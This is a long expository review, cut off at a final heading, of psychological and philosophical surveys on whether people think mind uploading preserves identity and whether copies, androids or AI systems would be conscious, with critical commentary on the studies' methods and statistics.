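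Thornton and colleagues also asked participants three questions from *Soma*, which Simon answers about himself in the game. He says that he is not troubled by no longer being strictly human, that his new existence directly continues his old one, and that it is as worth living as before. Participants had seen his answers but often gave different ones. Most were troubled about no longer being human, and they most often felt that they would have lost themselves. Most called the new existence a new chapter in their life, while only a minority saw it as a direct continuation. A majority thought it would be worth living.

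According to Thornton and colleagues, these views come closest to a theory of branching identity, on which the original and the copy are both the same person at the moment of uploading and then diverge. The answers give this interpretation little support, because someone who held the theory should have been willing to call the upload's life a direct continuation, and few participants did. The researchers admit that "new chapter" is ambiguous. People call a divorce or a move abroad a new chapter without doubting that they are still the same person, but a participant who thought the original person no longer existed could have chosen the same phrase.

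The questions also presupposed that participants would survive uploading. Participants had to say how they would perceive their own new existence, so a participant who thought uploading would kill her had to set that belief aside or choose an option that roughly fitted it.

In the same study, 38% said they would upload if their body were dying. Thornton and colleagues present this as an increase since 2020, but the difference of about 11 percentage points is only about 1.7 times its standard error. The two samples were also recruited differently, and participants in the later one had just spent an hour with Nathan and Simon.

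The 38% do not necessarily believe that they would survive, either. The dying patient in Gäb's hospital story has little to lose, so he may accept the salesman's offer even if he thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the upload would be him.

### A scientist who wakes up in a computer

Michael Laakasuo, a cognitive scientist at the University of Helsinki, leads a research programme on how people morally judge mind uploading. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies in which a total of 952 people read a story adapted from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In the story, a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that enter his brain and replace his neurons one by one. Each time a machine has replaced a neuron, a computer copies how that neuron works. When the computer has copied all of them, the machines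 shut down and the scientist's body falls limp to the ground. The scientist then wakes up inside the computer.

The story combines two procedures that philosophers usually keep apart. It begins as a gradual replacement, but the artificial neurons then stop working, and the scientist continues as a copy that the computer made while they were being installed. To avoid the problem of one person becoming two, Laakasuo and colleagues chose a procedure that destroys the brain. But just before the artificial neurons shut down, the computer holds a complete copy of a brain that is still working. A reader who notices this could see the ending as the death of one man and the start of another, as in the ordinary teleporter story.

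After reading the story, participants said how far they agreed with statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal" and "The scientist acted in a morally correct fashion". The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7 and looked for traits that predicted it.

Three traits were repeatedly associated with approval: the weight people give to purity in their moral judgments, sexual disgust, and enthusiasm for science fiction. The questionnaire measures the first with statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue". An example of the second is disgust at hearing two strangers having sex. The table shows the average change in approval for each additional point on a trait, holding the other traits in the analysis constant. The pilot study measured disapproval, so its signs are reversed here.

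| Study | Participants | Purity | Sexual disgust | Science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 268 American online workers | −0.25 | Not included | +0.10 |
| 1 | 160 visitors to a Finnish library | −0.27 | Not included | +0.24 |
| 2 | 221 visitors to the same library | −0.27 | −0.20 | +0.29 |
| 3 | 303 people recruited through Finnish student associations | −0.14 | −0.17 | +0.21 |

The effects are modest but consistent. In Study 3, the three traits together explained 9% of the variation in approval, and the best model in any of the studies explained about a third. Religious Americans were more likely to condemn the scientist, but among the Finns religiosity made no difference once the analysis included moral values such as purity.

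On average, participants did not find the procedure revolting. Their average ratings of how disgusting or dirty the scientist's actions were fell below 3 on a scale from 1 to 7. Sensitivity to germs and disease did not predict condemnation, so the tiny machines probably did not strike people as an infection. Laakasuo and colleagues speculate that people who are easily disgusted by sex may object to treating a mind as an object. Three years later, Laakasuo told a reporter that his group had repeatedly found the link between sexual disgust and condemnation but still could not explain it.

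Laakasuo and colleagues also conclude that people's natural dualism affects how they judge new technology, but they did not measure dualism in any of the four studies. A participant can value chastity and dislike uploading without believing that minds are separate from bodies, and a convinced dualist may see nothing wrong with uploading a mind.

### Computer, android, artificial brain or chimpanzee

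In Study 1, the scientist woke up in a computer, an android body, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee, depending on which version participants read. The researchers thought people might be more tolerant of the android and the chimpanzee because these resemble us more. They found no significant difference between the four versions, and concluded that people object to transferring a mind, wherever it ends up.

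This conclusion is stronger than the data justify. Only about 40 people read each version. With groups that small, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.6 standard deviations, which is fairly large, so smaller differences could easily have been missed. More importantly, the scientist's mind arrived safely in every version, so the result is weak evidence about whether people think a computer and a chimpanzee's body are equally good places for a mind to continue.

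In Study 2, the scientist swallowed the machines in a capsule, in case the needle had put people off. Some participants read that only his brain activity stopped, and others that his heart stopped as well. Half of the participants also read how he felt after the transfer, which the researchers included to make it obvious that "the scientist is, in fact, still alive after the transfer". Neither the stopped heart nor the description of his feelings affected approval, and a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations would probably have shown up.

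The researchers took these results and two others as evidence that uploading is "most likely not viewed as 'death' or 'dying'". People who were more anxious about death approved of the scientist more, and people who condemned suicide apparently did too. If readers had seen the procedure as suicide, those who condemn suicide should have condemned the scientist.

The suicide result may be the wrong way round. The scale consisted of statements such as "People should have the right to take their own lives", and according to the article, higher scores meant more approval of suicide. On that scoring, the published positive coefficient (0.15) means that people who accepted suicide were also more accepting of uploading, as one would expect if some readers did see a resemblance between the two. Either the description of the scale or the interpretation of the result must be mistaken. The association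 disappeared when the researchers took participants' moral values into account.

The result for death anxiety is more plausible, since someone afraid of dying has a reason to welcome an escape. But it was also weak, and no longer significant in the final analysis, which included sexual disgust.

### Approval with and without survival

All of these inferences have a more basic problem. Participants read that the scientist wakes up inside the computer, so they were judging whether it was right for him to do something that, as far as they knew, he had survived. Their approval cannot show that they believe people survive uploading, just as approval of a time traveller in a film cannot show that the audience believes in time travel.

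This may also be why describing the scientist's feelings had no effect, since readers already knew that he was awake. Forstmann and Burgmer's hamster stories are better in this respect, because participants learned that the copy was physically perfect but had to decide for themselves what had happened to the mind.

Participants who doubted the ending could still have approved. Many people think adults may risk or end their own lives, so participants could believe the scientist had died and still think the decision was his to make. A technology can also seem worth rewarding even if its inventor dies testing it.

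Disapproval of uploading is equally poor evidence of whether people think an uploaded person lives on. Some of Thornton's participants objected that humans should not try to be God, or that God had decided how long they would live. These are reasons to refuse uploading even if it works, and perhaps especially if it works. About a quarter of her sample wanted neither immortality nor a fixed extension of life, and one of them wrote that "there is a charm in becoming compost." Others worried about boredom, or about a life sentence with no option to die, which would concern only someone who expected to survive.

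The same problem affects the programme's later work. *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (Dolan, 2021) reports on a survey in which Laakasuo and colleagues questioned 1,007 people about uploading, personality and moral dilemmas. Machiavellian people, who are manipulative and think the end justifies the means, were more likely to approve of uploading, even when the researchers controlled for how willing people were to sacrifice one person for the greater good. Psychopathic traits were only weakly associated with approval.

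Laakasuo worries that a few selfish people may promote the technology because they want to be immortal. That motive makes sense only if they think they would survive uploading, and approving of uploading does not show that they think so. A simpler possibility is that people who think the end justifies the means are slow to condemn anybody for using unusual means, whatever they believe about uploading. A third article, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), links disapproval to belief in a soul or an afterlife, but it too concerns moral approval.

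### Asking about survival directly

A direct question would need a story that stops before anyone wakes up. Participants could read that the scientist's body is dead, that the program is running, and that it answers to his name and describes his childhood correctly. They could then choose between four answers:

- The scientist is now in the computer.
- Someone else, exactly like him, is in the computer.
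- Nobody is there.
- I can't tell.

The third answer matters because some people's only reason for denying that the scientist survives may be that they think the program has no mind. The researcher would ask separately whether the scientist should have uploaded himself. The researcher could also give half of the participants Laakasuo's original ending. If that ending made more people say that the scientist had survived, but did not change how many approved, then approval must depend mostly on something other than whether people think he survived.

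It may not matter much whether the story is about the participant or a scientist. According to *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments*, Nichols and Bruno tried both versions of their stories about operations and found the same pattern of answers.

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked a sample of the general public such a question. The closest evidence comes from *Should death do us part?* (Nairn and Bhargava, 2026), which analysed 1,012 YouTube comments on the 2021 documentary *Artificial Immortality*. It classed 417 of the comments as sceptical of digital immortality. Some commenters denied survival outright, for example by writing that "a copy of you isn't you." Another 233 comments were religious or spiritual, and many of these said that a soul cannot be uploaded.

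The comments show that the objection occurs to some viewers without a researcher's prompting, but not how common it is. Commenters are not a random sample even of the video's viewers, and viewers who found the idea convincing may have had less to write about. The documentary also features "mind twins", avatars built from someone's messages, pictures and recordings. A person who denies that such an avatar is her grandfather could still accept that an emulation of his whole brain would be him.

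Some of the 417 comments were not about identity. Their writers thought the brain is too complex to replicate, or that science does not understand consciousness well enough. Such doubts are a separate reason for saying no, and experts have them too. In October 2025, 334 US physicians gave a median estimate of 25.5% for the probability that preserving a brain under ideal conditions would keep enough neural information for future revival. A physician who thinks the information would be lost will not expect a preserved patient to come back, but may still believe that a perfect emulation would be the patient.

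People who work on preserving the dead or dying in the hope of reviving them later also disagree about whether an uploaded person would live on. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 of them. Most agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections, which an emulation could in principle reproduce. As a group, they considered emulation the revival method that engineers are most likely to develop first, but they were divided on whether it would be genuine revival.

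### Survival or death, according to philosophers

Philosophers have answered the direct question. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. One of these was "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" The wording takes the technology for granted and does not mention anyone waking up. Another question was about a teleporter that uses new matter. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give these figures for philosophers who accepted or leaned towards each answer:

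| Procedure | Philosophers who answered | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleporter with new matter | 1,575 | 35% | 40% | 26% |
| Mind uploading | 1,016 | 27% | 54% | 19% |

Among philosophers who took a side, nearly half thought that people survive teleportation, but only about a third thought that they survive uploading. The philosophers who took a side on each question were not all the same people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some philosophers think people survive teleportation but not uploading. The most obvious difference between the two procedures is that teleportation produces a living brain, while uploading produces an emulation that runs on a computer.

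The 27% of philosophers who chose survival were saying what they thought would happen, whereas the 28% of Thornton's participants who would accept surviving as a copy were saying what they would tolerate, so the similarity between the figures is a coincidence. Philosophers also distinguish what they think would happen from what they would accept. When the survey asked whether they would choose immortality, 45% said yes and 41% said no, and presumably not all of those who said no thought it impossible.

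The survey also shows that people can call uploading death without being dualists. About 52% of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind, so even if all of the other 48% called uploading death, they could not account for the full 54% who did. If those who answered the uploading question were typical of the rest, at least 6% of the philosophers are physicalists who think that uploading kills people, and the true figure is probably much higher.

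Their views on personal identity suggest the same thing. About 44% favoured a psychological view, on which a person continues as long as the right psychological connections do. On the same assumption, at least 16% of the philosophers hold this view but did not say that people survive uploading, though the view might seem to imply it. Some may think the connections must run through the original brain, and others may doubt that an emulation would have any psychology.

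## Whether a copy is thought conscious, and whether its material matters

Philosophers who doubt that an emulation would have any psychology can call uploading death without asking whose mind the computer holds. The hamster experiments reveal little about this doubt, because they tested whether participants thought a copy would keep particular memories, fears and skills. A copy could lose all of these and still see colours and feel pain. A few researchers have asked participants whether a copy would feel anything at all, and some have varied the copy's material.

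### Zombies and duplicates

Philosophers use zombies, imaginary duplicates without consciousness, to argue against physicalism. The argument is that if we can coherently imagine such a being, it is possible, and if it is possible, consciousness must be something beyond the physical facts. In *Zombie Intuitions*, Fischer and Sytsma (2021) suspected that the word "zombie" makes this argument more persuasive than it should be. Most people know zombies from horror films, where they are rotting, slow and dead inside. Philosophers tell readers to forget all this, but Fischer and Sytsma thought readers might not fully manage it.

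Participants read a story in which scientists scan a person and build an exact physical duplicate, molecule by molecule. It has the same kind of body and brain and behaves just like the original, but "all is dark inside". Half of the participants read about a "zombie" and the other half about a "duplicate", but the stories were otherwise identical. Participants then rated statements about this being from 1 ("totally disagree") to 7 ("totally agree").

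Of 638 eligible participants, 247 passed the checks on attention and comprehension. Fischer and Sytsma based their percentages on the 188 of these who also agreed that the being had a brain just like the original's and behaved no differently. The table shows how many of these 188 disagreed with each statement about consciousness.

| Statement about the being | Called a "zombie" (93 people) | Called a "duplicate" (95 people) |
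|---|---|---|
| It can have conscious experiences | 32.3% | 20.0% |
| It has an inner mental life, with feelings and emotions | 39.8% | 20.0% |
| It is sentient and experiences its surroundings | 31.2% | 15.8% |
| There is something it would feel like to be it | 31.2% | 22.1% |

For the first three statements, calling the being a zombie made people between 1.6 and 2 times as likely to deny that it was conscious. Fischer and Sytsma used one-tailed tests, which detect a difference only in the predicted direction. With two-tailed tests, the difference would still be significant for the second and third statements, but not for the first (p = .08). The last statement is the formula philosophers use to explain consciousness, and many participants seem not to have understood it. Some who agreed with the other three gave it a neutral rating.

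Some of the people who didn't deny that the duplicate was conscious gave neutral ratings, so not all of them were sure that it was. But in the full group of 247, the average ratings of the first three statements were clearly above the midpoint for the duplicate and close to it for the zombie. So most people who accept that a copy has the same brain and behaviour don't deny that it has experiences, even after reading that it is dark inside.

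The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Fischer & Sytsma's "Zombie Intuitions"* includes replies by several philosophers, among them David Chalmers, the chief defender of the zombie argument. In *Comments on Fischer and Sytsma (2021)*, Chalmers finds the result unsurprising because a zombie is non-conscious by definition. He would say no if asked whether a zombie duplicate of him would be conscious, but "Yes, of course!" if asked the same about a duplicate. Neither answer shows whether a non-conscious duplicate is conceivable, as the argument requires.

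This is a serious objection to the experiment as a test of the zombie argument. It matters little for finding out what people expect of copies, because "Would a duplicate be conscious?" is the right question for that purpose. Still, agreeing that the duplicate is conscious doesn't show that a participant thinks consciousness is physical. The participant may be a property dualist like Chalmers, who doesn't think consciousness is physical but expects his duplicate to have it.

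Frankish makes a related point in *Zombies, duplicates, and theories of consciousness*, although he is a physicalist and welcomes the result. He distinguishes a bare duplicate, which has all the original's physical properties and no others, from a rich one, which also has whatever normally accompanies them. To imagine a zombie, people have to imagine a bare duplicate, and may have to suspend the laws of nature, as they would to imagine a duplicate fire that doesn't burn. Participants who read "duplicate" may have pictured a rich one. If so, that neutral word hides their dualist intuitions, just as "zombie" may hide physicalist ones.

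Liu, in *All is Dark Inside*, thinks many participants did not understand the metaphor. The story did not make clear that the darkness concerned experience, and "dark" can also mean sinister or gloomy. In one of Fischer and Sytsma's own preliminary studies, people thought beings described as dark inside had experiences, perhaps unhappy ones. Liu suggests telling participants that something is strange about the duplicate's mind, as if "the lights are on but nobody is home". Fischer and Sytsma doubt that clearer wording would change much. They cite an earlier study in which only 8% and 12% of undergraduates judged similar cases possible when they were described literally. Liu replies that those students may have been judging what the laws of nature allow.

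If participants ignored the metaphor, as Liu thinks many did, their answers show what they think of an ordinary exact copy, and about a fifth or fewer deny that it is conscious. If the metaphor led some participants to deny this, even fewer would presumably have done so without it. However, participants also read that the copy behaves just like the original. They may have inferred that it is conscious from its behaviour, as we do with other people, without having any view about whether the right kind of brain is enough for consciousness.

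### Living tissue or a computer

Sytsma and Snater, in *Supplemental Materials for "Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will"*, describe an experiment that compared two materials without promising that the duplicate would behave identically. They asked 886 people to imagine that scientists had scanned them and made a duplicate. For 404 of them, it was an exact physical duplicate, built molecule by molecule. The other 482 imagined a form of mind uploading with a body added, in which the duplicate was an android that looked exactly like them on the outside and contained a computer running a perfect simulation of their working brain.

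Participants rated 25 statements about what the duplicate would be like, from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 7 ("agree strongly"). The table shows the average ratings for eight of them.

| The duplicate would… | Physical duplicate | Android | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| feel pain when injured | 4.88 | 4.25 | 0.63 |
| deserve human rights | 5.07 | 4.46 | 0.61 |
| be alive | 4.96 | 4.47 | 0.49 |
| have emotions | 4.79 | 4.40 | 0.39 |
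| be conscious | 4.79 | 4.70 | 0.09 |
| see colours | 5.66 | 5.61 | 0.05 |
| understand English | 5.46 | 5.81 | −0.35 |
| have memories of past events | 4.39 | 4.78 | −0.39 |

On average, participants in Sytsma and Snater's study agreed slightly that each duplicate would be conscious, and the material made almost no difference. The mean ratings differed by 0.09 points, with a standard error of about 0.14, so a true advantage for living tissue of more than about 0.4 points is unlikely. After Sytsma and Snater corrected for 25 comparisons, only the differences for pain, human rights and being alive were statistically significant.

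The android may have done so well because "conscious" has several meanings. Sytsma and Snater checked several dictionaries and found that it can mean awake, or aware of one's surroundings, as well as able to feel. A participant could call a machine with working cameras and microphones conscious in the sense of being aware of its surroundings, while doubting that it feels anything. Pain and emotion are harder to interpret as mere awareness of surroundings, and living tissue had more of an advantage for these states. Even so, the android's average rating for pain was slightly above the midpoint. Some people who gave it a low rating for pain may have wondered whether it had nerves in its skin, since the story describes its brain in more detail than its body.

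Memory showed the opposite pattern, with memories of past events receiving the lowest average of all 25 statements for the physical duplicate but not for the android. The difference between the two was not significant after the correction, so it may be due to chance. But it would fit the earlier experiments, in which people thought a machine copied a robot's programming better than a hamster's memories. The strict meaning of "remember" can't easily explain the difference, because the android has no more of a past than the physical duplicate. People are used to computers storing and copying information, so they may trust a simulation to contain what a scan recorded.

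Participants also gave the physical duplicate higher ratings for being conscious, thinking (5.21) and seeing colours than for having the original's memories.

The comparison may understate the advantage of living tissue. The story about the physical duplicate reminded readers that if a person had a non-physical soul or mind, the scientists would not be able to duplicate it. The story about the android had no such reminder, so anyone who believes in souls had an extra reason to give the physical duplicate low ratings. Even so, the physical duplicate's average ratings were above the midpoint on every statement.

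Careless answers may also have made the measured difference smaller. Sytsma and Snater recruited participants by advertising a free personality test on Google and reported results for the full sample. Fischer and Sytsma recruited the same way, and 28.5% of their eligible participants failed an attention check. If a similar share of the 886 participants answered without reading properly, the true difference would be about 0.9 points for pain but still only about 0.13 for consciousness.

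As with Bert's mental properties, answers varied widely around the averages. The standard deviation was 2.01 for consciousness, 2.21 for human rights and 2.28 for pain, which means many people must have chosen answers at or near the two ends of the scale. The participants came from more than 100 countries and were 25 years old on average, but age, country and religion explained little of the disagreement.

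### A colleague called Emma

Ali Ladak and Lucius Caviola found much more scepticism when they asked Americans about future machines. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports one main and four supplementary preregistered experiments with 3,455 people in total. On average, participants attributed little consciousness to even the most advanced AI, about as much as to an ant and far less than to a chimpanzee or a human.

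Caviola described the main experiment in an interview, PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds*. More than 1,000 people imagined having a video call in 2100 with a new colleague, Emma, who is friendly, a little shy at first, and talks about her life and dreams. They then learn that she is an AI designed to be indistinguishable from a human. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much Emma has real feelings, and did the same for ChatGPT, an ant, a chimpanzee and a human. Each participant read one of six versions of the scenario, most of which added something to the previous version.

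| Version of Emma | Average rating, as Caviola describes it |
|---|---|
| An AI, met once on a video call | Slightly above ChatGPT |
| Experts also agree that she is conscious | Between ChatGPT and the ant |
| Participants also talk to her daily for a year and form a strong bond | Still below the ant |
| She is also an exact digital copy of a human brain | Very slightly below the ant |
| She also has a robotic body that looks and moves like a human one | Level with the ant |
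| A childhood friend whose brain surgeons replaced with chips, neuron by neuron | Above the ant, but closer to it than to the chimpanzee |

His approximate figures for the comparisons were 10 for ChatGPT, 45 for the ant, almost 100 for the human, and a little less than that for the chimpanzee.

These figures make the headline less dramatic, because participants rated the ant near the middle of the scale. An exact digital copy of a human brain therefore averaged only a little below the middle, far above the ordinary AI that participants met once. This version also included the expert consensus and the year of friendship, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the brain copy itself. According to the abstract, describing the AI as a brain copy raised the ratings, as did each of the other additions.

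The largest increase came when a human gradually became the machine. In this version, Emma is a friend since childhood who chooses to have the operation. At every step she says she still feels the same, and by the end a chip in her skull controls her own living body. The machine in the previous version had a robotic body and no human past, so the increase could be due to the living body, the shared memories, Emma's reports or the gradual procedure.

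Other experiments make two of these explanations less likely. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, describes a similar experiment set in 2200. One version of Emma had a biological body and a chip containing an exact digital replica of a human brain. The living body did not raise her ratings above those of the other versions. He also reports an experiment in which a chatbot claimed to be sentient and described its suffering in detail whenever participants chose to harm it for money. Ratings of its capacity to suffer rose only from 9.5 to 15.1 out of 100. People evidently give little weight to a machine's reports about its own feelings, although they may trust an old friend more than a chatbot.

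That leaves Emma's human past and the gradual change. Someone who is sure that Emma was conscious before the operation has to decide when her feelings stopped, and replacing one neuron does not seem enough to end them. Someone who meets a finished machine does not face this problem. But the chip at the end of the operation does the same job as a chip that engineers built in one go, so a functionalist should expect both to be conscious, or neither. Participants who rated them differently were judging consciousness partly by the chip's history, much as people use history to decide which of two ships is the original.

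### Why the android did better than Emma

Sytsma and Snater's android and the fourth version of Emma are similar, since each runs a perfect copy of a human brain on a computer. The android's average consciousness rating of 4.70 is about 62% of the way up its scale, while the figure for Emma is a little under 45%. Ladak and Caviola asked about real feelings, however, so the android's rating for emotions, which is 57% of the way up, is a better comparison. The gap between the experiments is then about 12 percentage points or slightly more, much smaller than the difference between "participants tended to agree that the android is conscious" and "participants thought that advanced AI is like an ant" would suggest.

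The scales also measure different things. Sytsma and Snater asked how strongly people agreed that the android would have emotions, while Ladak and Caviola asked how much real feeling Emma had. Someone who is certain that both machines have faint feelings could give the android a 7 and Emma a 20. Caviola points out that uncertainty also affects ratings of how much a machine feels, because people who are almost sure that ChatGPT feels nothing will often choose a number slightly above zero. He uses this to explain why two-thirds of participants in one survey attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT, although the median rating was only 16 out of 100.

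Ladak and Caviola's participants rated a human and a chimpanzee on the same scale as Emma. Someone who gives a human 100, a chimpanzee 90 and Emma 45 thinks Emma is much less conscious than either. Sytsma and Snater's participants did not rate the original person, so their rating of 4.70 for the duplicate may mean "conscious, as far as a machine can be", and they might have given a human nearly 7. All 25 statements in their study also attributed something to the duplicate, so a habit of agreeing with statements would have raised its ratings.

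Wording is another likely cause. Participants who read about the android were told it was a duplicate "of you", which invited them to imagine being it. Those who read about Emma learned she was an AI only after taking her for a human, so some may have felt tricked, and the question about "real" feelings then reminded them that hers could be fake. Timing may also have contributed. Sytsma and Snater checked their dictionaries in August 2021, so they probably collected their data around then, before ChatGPT was released. Ladak and Caviola's participants already knew a machine that talks like a person, and almost none of them thought it had feelings.

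Human origin would explain the pattern across both experiments. Participants gave the lowest ratings to an AI that engineers had designed, higher ones to a copy of an unnamed human's brain, and higher ones still to a friend who had turned into a machine. The copy of the participant's own brain also received high ratings. Going by Caviola's description, the friend's average rating must have been somewhere between 45 and 70, a range that includes the android's. If origin explains the ratings, the two experiments' results may be consistent for machines that began as a particular person.

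Ladak and Caviola's main experiment did not separate the effect of Emma's material from the effect of her being manufactured. She differed from the human on the list in both ways, and the experiment did not include a copy made of living tissue. Participants often mentioned her lack of biology when they explained their low ratings, which seems to show that the material matters a great deal. But Caviola himself suggests that people may deny feelings to anything artificial, even if it is biologically indistinguishable from a human. Another experiment he describes has the same problem, because a "digital human" also has to be made rather than born. Participants thought it about half as sentient as a biological human, although they had read that its capacity for experience was exactly the same.

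In Sytsma and Snater's comparison, scientists made both duplicates from a scan, which avoids this problem. Having a computer for a brain lowered the pain rating by about a tenth of the scale and barely changed the consciousness rating. The reminder about souls may have made these effects look smaller than they are, but the true effects would have to be much larger for a lack of living tissue to be the main reason for Emma's low ratings.

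### Forecasts by experts and the public

Experts are much more willing than Emma's judges to accept conscious machines. In the PRISM interview, Caviola says that he and Brad Saad surveyed 67 people, including specialists in digital minds, philosophers of mind, AI researchers and forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, which could be a simulation of a brain, and asked only about systems with at least a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median estimates were 90% that such a mind is possible in principle, 73% that somebody will ever create one, 50% that one will exist by 2050 and 65% that one will exist by the end of the century.

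Caviola acknowledges that people who study digital minds may do so because they already take them seriously. He adds that a separate survey of AI researchers, whom his group found through their publications, produced very similar answers.

The experts thought brain simulations were more likely to be conscious in principle than machine learning systems, although they expected machine learning to produce the first digital mind. The public's ratings of Emma follow the same order, with the brain copy above the AI that only behaves like a human. Experts and laypeople may therefore agree more on which machines are the best candidates for consciousness than on how likely those machines are to be conscious.

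Caviola contrasts the experts' 90% with about 23% for the public, but the first figure is the probability that a typical expert gave, while the second is the share of ordinary people who think AI consciousness is possible. The public's answers also depend on the survey. In the Emma experiment, whose scenario is set in 2200, 44% of participants thought that AI could never have feelings, 31% were unsure and 25% thought it possible.

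The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) present in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, has found less resistance. Caviola reports that 24% of the survey's American respondents in 2023 considered AI sentience impossible, 38% were unsure and 38% considered it possible. Surveys may differ partly because they recruit different people. Because much research on digital minds uses Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies, Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024* compared 1,510 American adults from Prolific with 1,099 from the polling company Ipsos for the newest wave.

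Another survey of Americans produced estimates even closer to the experts'. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Noemi Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 750 members of the public to predict whether future AI systems would have subjective experience. Caviola reports a median estimate of 50% by 2050, the same as the experts', and 90% by the end of the century, higher than theirs. The experts had a stricter definition, so the match may be partly accidental. A general question about future AI lets people imagine whatever machine they would find convincing, whereas in the Emma story they must judge whether a particular machine is good enough.

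## Whether dualists deny minds to copies and to machines

People disagree widely about copies and machines, so the average ratings hide much of what they think. If people deny minds to copies because they are dualists, those who believe in souls or in minds without bodies should be the most likely to do so, and this should explain some of the disagreement. Several researchers asked about these beliefs in the same questionnaire as the imagined procedure, so their data allow a rough test.

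### Stated dualism and the hamster's mind

Explicit dualism means agreeing, when asked directly, that minds can exist apart from bodies. Forstmann and Burgmer measured explicit dualism in Study 3b, after the 108 German students had judged Jimmy and Bert. The students chose which of seven diagrams best fitted their own view. Each diagram showed two circles, labelled "body" and "mind", which were closer together in each successive diagram. The students also rated four statements, such as "Minds can exist independently of bodies".

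Students who gave more dualist answers tended to have larger retention gaps, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was .17 for the diagrams (p = .073) and .22 for the statements (p = .017). Squared, these correlations mean that the diagrams shared about 3% of their variation with the retention gap, and the statements about 5%. With only 108 students, the second correlation is imprecise, and its true value could plausibly lie between about .03 and .39.

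The questionnaire's low reliability could have made a strong relationship look weak. Its four statements had a reliability of .43, which implies an average correlation of only about .16 between any two of them. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability, which raises the correlation between explicit dualism and the retention gap from .22 to about .34. Even with a perfectly reliable questionnaire, explicit dualism would probably have accounted for only about 11% of the variation in the retention gap.

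The diagrams are ambiguous too, as the same two psychologists acknowledged ten years later. Overlapping circles could mean that mind and body are the same thing, that they affect each other, or that they work together as a system. A substance dualist who thinks the soul constantly acts on the body might choose them as readily as a physicalist would.

Forstmann and Burgmer, in *The nature of mind scale (NOMS)*, replaced such measures with 24 statements about eight philosophical positions, which they tested on 1,074 people. Three positions were the most popular:

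- interactionism, on which mind and body are distinct but affect each other
- non-reductive physicalism, on which mental states depend on physical ones but nobody can reduce them to physical ones
- mystical monism, on which everything is part of one ultimate reality

The first of these is a kind of dualism and the second a kind of physicalism, but among 206 students at a British university, those who agreed more with one tended to agree more with the other (r = .44). Some of this correlation may come from the wording, because a physicalist can also accept that mind and body "interact through a two-way causal relationship". Still, many people do not seem to hold one position and reject the others. Berent argues in her Cognitive Science Society summary that people's sense of self may be contradictory, so asking whether they think the psyche is purely ethereal or purely physical will not identify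 the dualists.

Forstmann and Burgmer suggested in the hamster article that explicit and intuitive dualism may be partly independent. Someone could be an intuitive dualist, feeling as if they occupied their body, but have learned at school that the mind is the brain. The German students may be an example. They averaged about 3.1 out of 7 on the diagrams, which is on the physicalist side of the midpoint, but the two German samples had the largest gaps in the article.

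This suggestion makes the theory difficult to test with correlations, because a weak correlation does not count against it, although a strong one would have supported it. The theory does predict, however, that people who accept dualism should show the full gap, since they have no reason to use what they have learned to correct the dualist intuition they started from. The weak positive correlations fit this prediction, but they would also fit many other theories.

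### Belief in an afterlife and approval of uploading

In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo's group reanalyzed a much larger data set, the survey of 1,007 people that linked Machiavellianism to approval of uploading, to compare people with different beliefs about death. Participants read about the scientist who uploads himself and rated how much they approved. They then chose one of six statements about what happens to a person's "conscious personality" when the body dies. The researchers combined these statements into three groups.

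| Belief about the conscious personality | Participants | Average approval (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| It ends when the body dies | 298 | 4.58 |
| Completely uncertain | 369 | 4.21 |
| It survives in some form | 340 | 3.91 |

All three differences are statistically significant but modest. The top and bottom groups differ by 0.67 points, a little under half a standard deviation, and afterlife belief accounts for only about 3% of the variation in approval. Believers were roughly neutral about uploading, averaging 3.91, almost exactly the midpoint of the scale.

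The researchers think people who expect to survive death are more likely to disapprove of uploading because they see it as a kind of suicide, or as taking a decision about life and death that belongs to God, than because they have no need of a computer. Having no need of one would explain a lack of interest but not moral disapproval, the researchers point out, since people who do not need glasses rarely condemn those who wear them. A believer could object for either religious reason and still think that the scientist's mind had reached the computer.

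Belief in souls cannot be the whole explanation, either. In the survey, people who felt more strongly that their lives matter in the universe as a whole approved of uploading less, even among those who thought that nothing survives death. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, so the results would need to be confirmed in another sample.

The group of believers also mixes people who should expect different things from uploading. Some chose a statement about reincarnation, in which the conscious personality leaves one body and enters another, while others chose a statement that the personality lives on forever without taking a new body. Belief in reincarnation already allows a mind to change bodies, so it would have been useful to see whether the people who held it were more tolerant of the scientist.

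### Religious Americans and religious Finns

The link between religion and condemnation of uploading is largely similar in the United States and Finland when one compares the same stage of the US and Finnish analyses. Laakasuo and colleagues had earlier reported that religious people condemned uploading more in the United States, while religion seemed to make no difference in Finland. They attributed this contrast to the United States being among the most religious Western countries and Finland among the most secular.

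| Change in approval for each extra point of religiosity | United States (268 people) | Finland (160 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the analysis included moral values | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| After the analysis included moral values | −0.10 | −0.01 |

The American study measured disapproval, so the table reverses its signs. Without controls for moral values, the estimated effect of religion was the same in both countries. With them, the two estimates differ by 0.09, about one standard error of that difference, so chance could easily have produced it.

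In Finland, religion affected views of uploading through two moral values, purity and respect for authority. This again suggests that religious people object to uploading for moral reasons, though they may also doubt that a mind can be uploaded.

### Religion and the minds of duplicates

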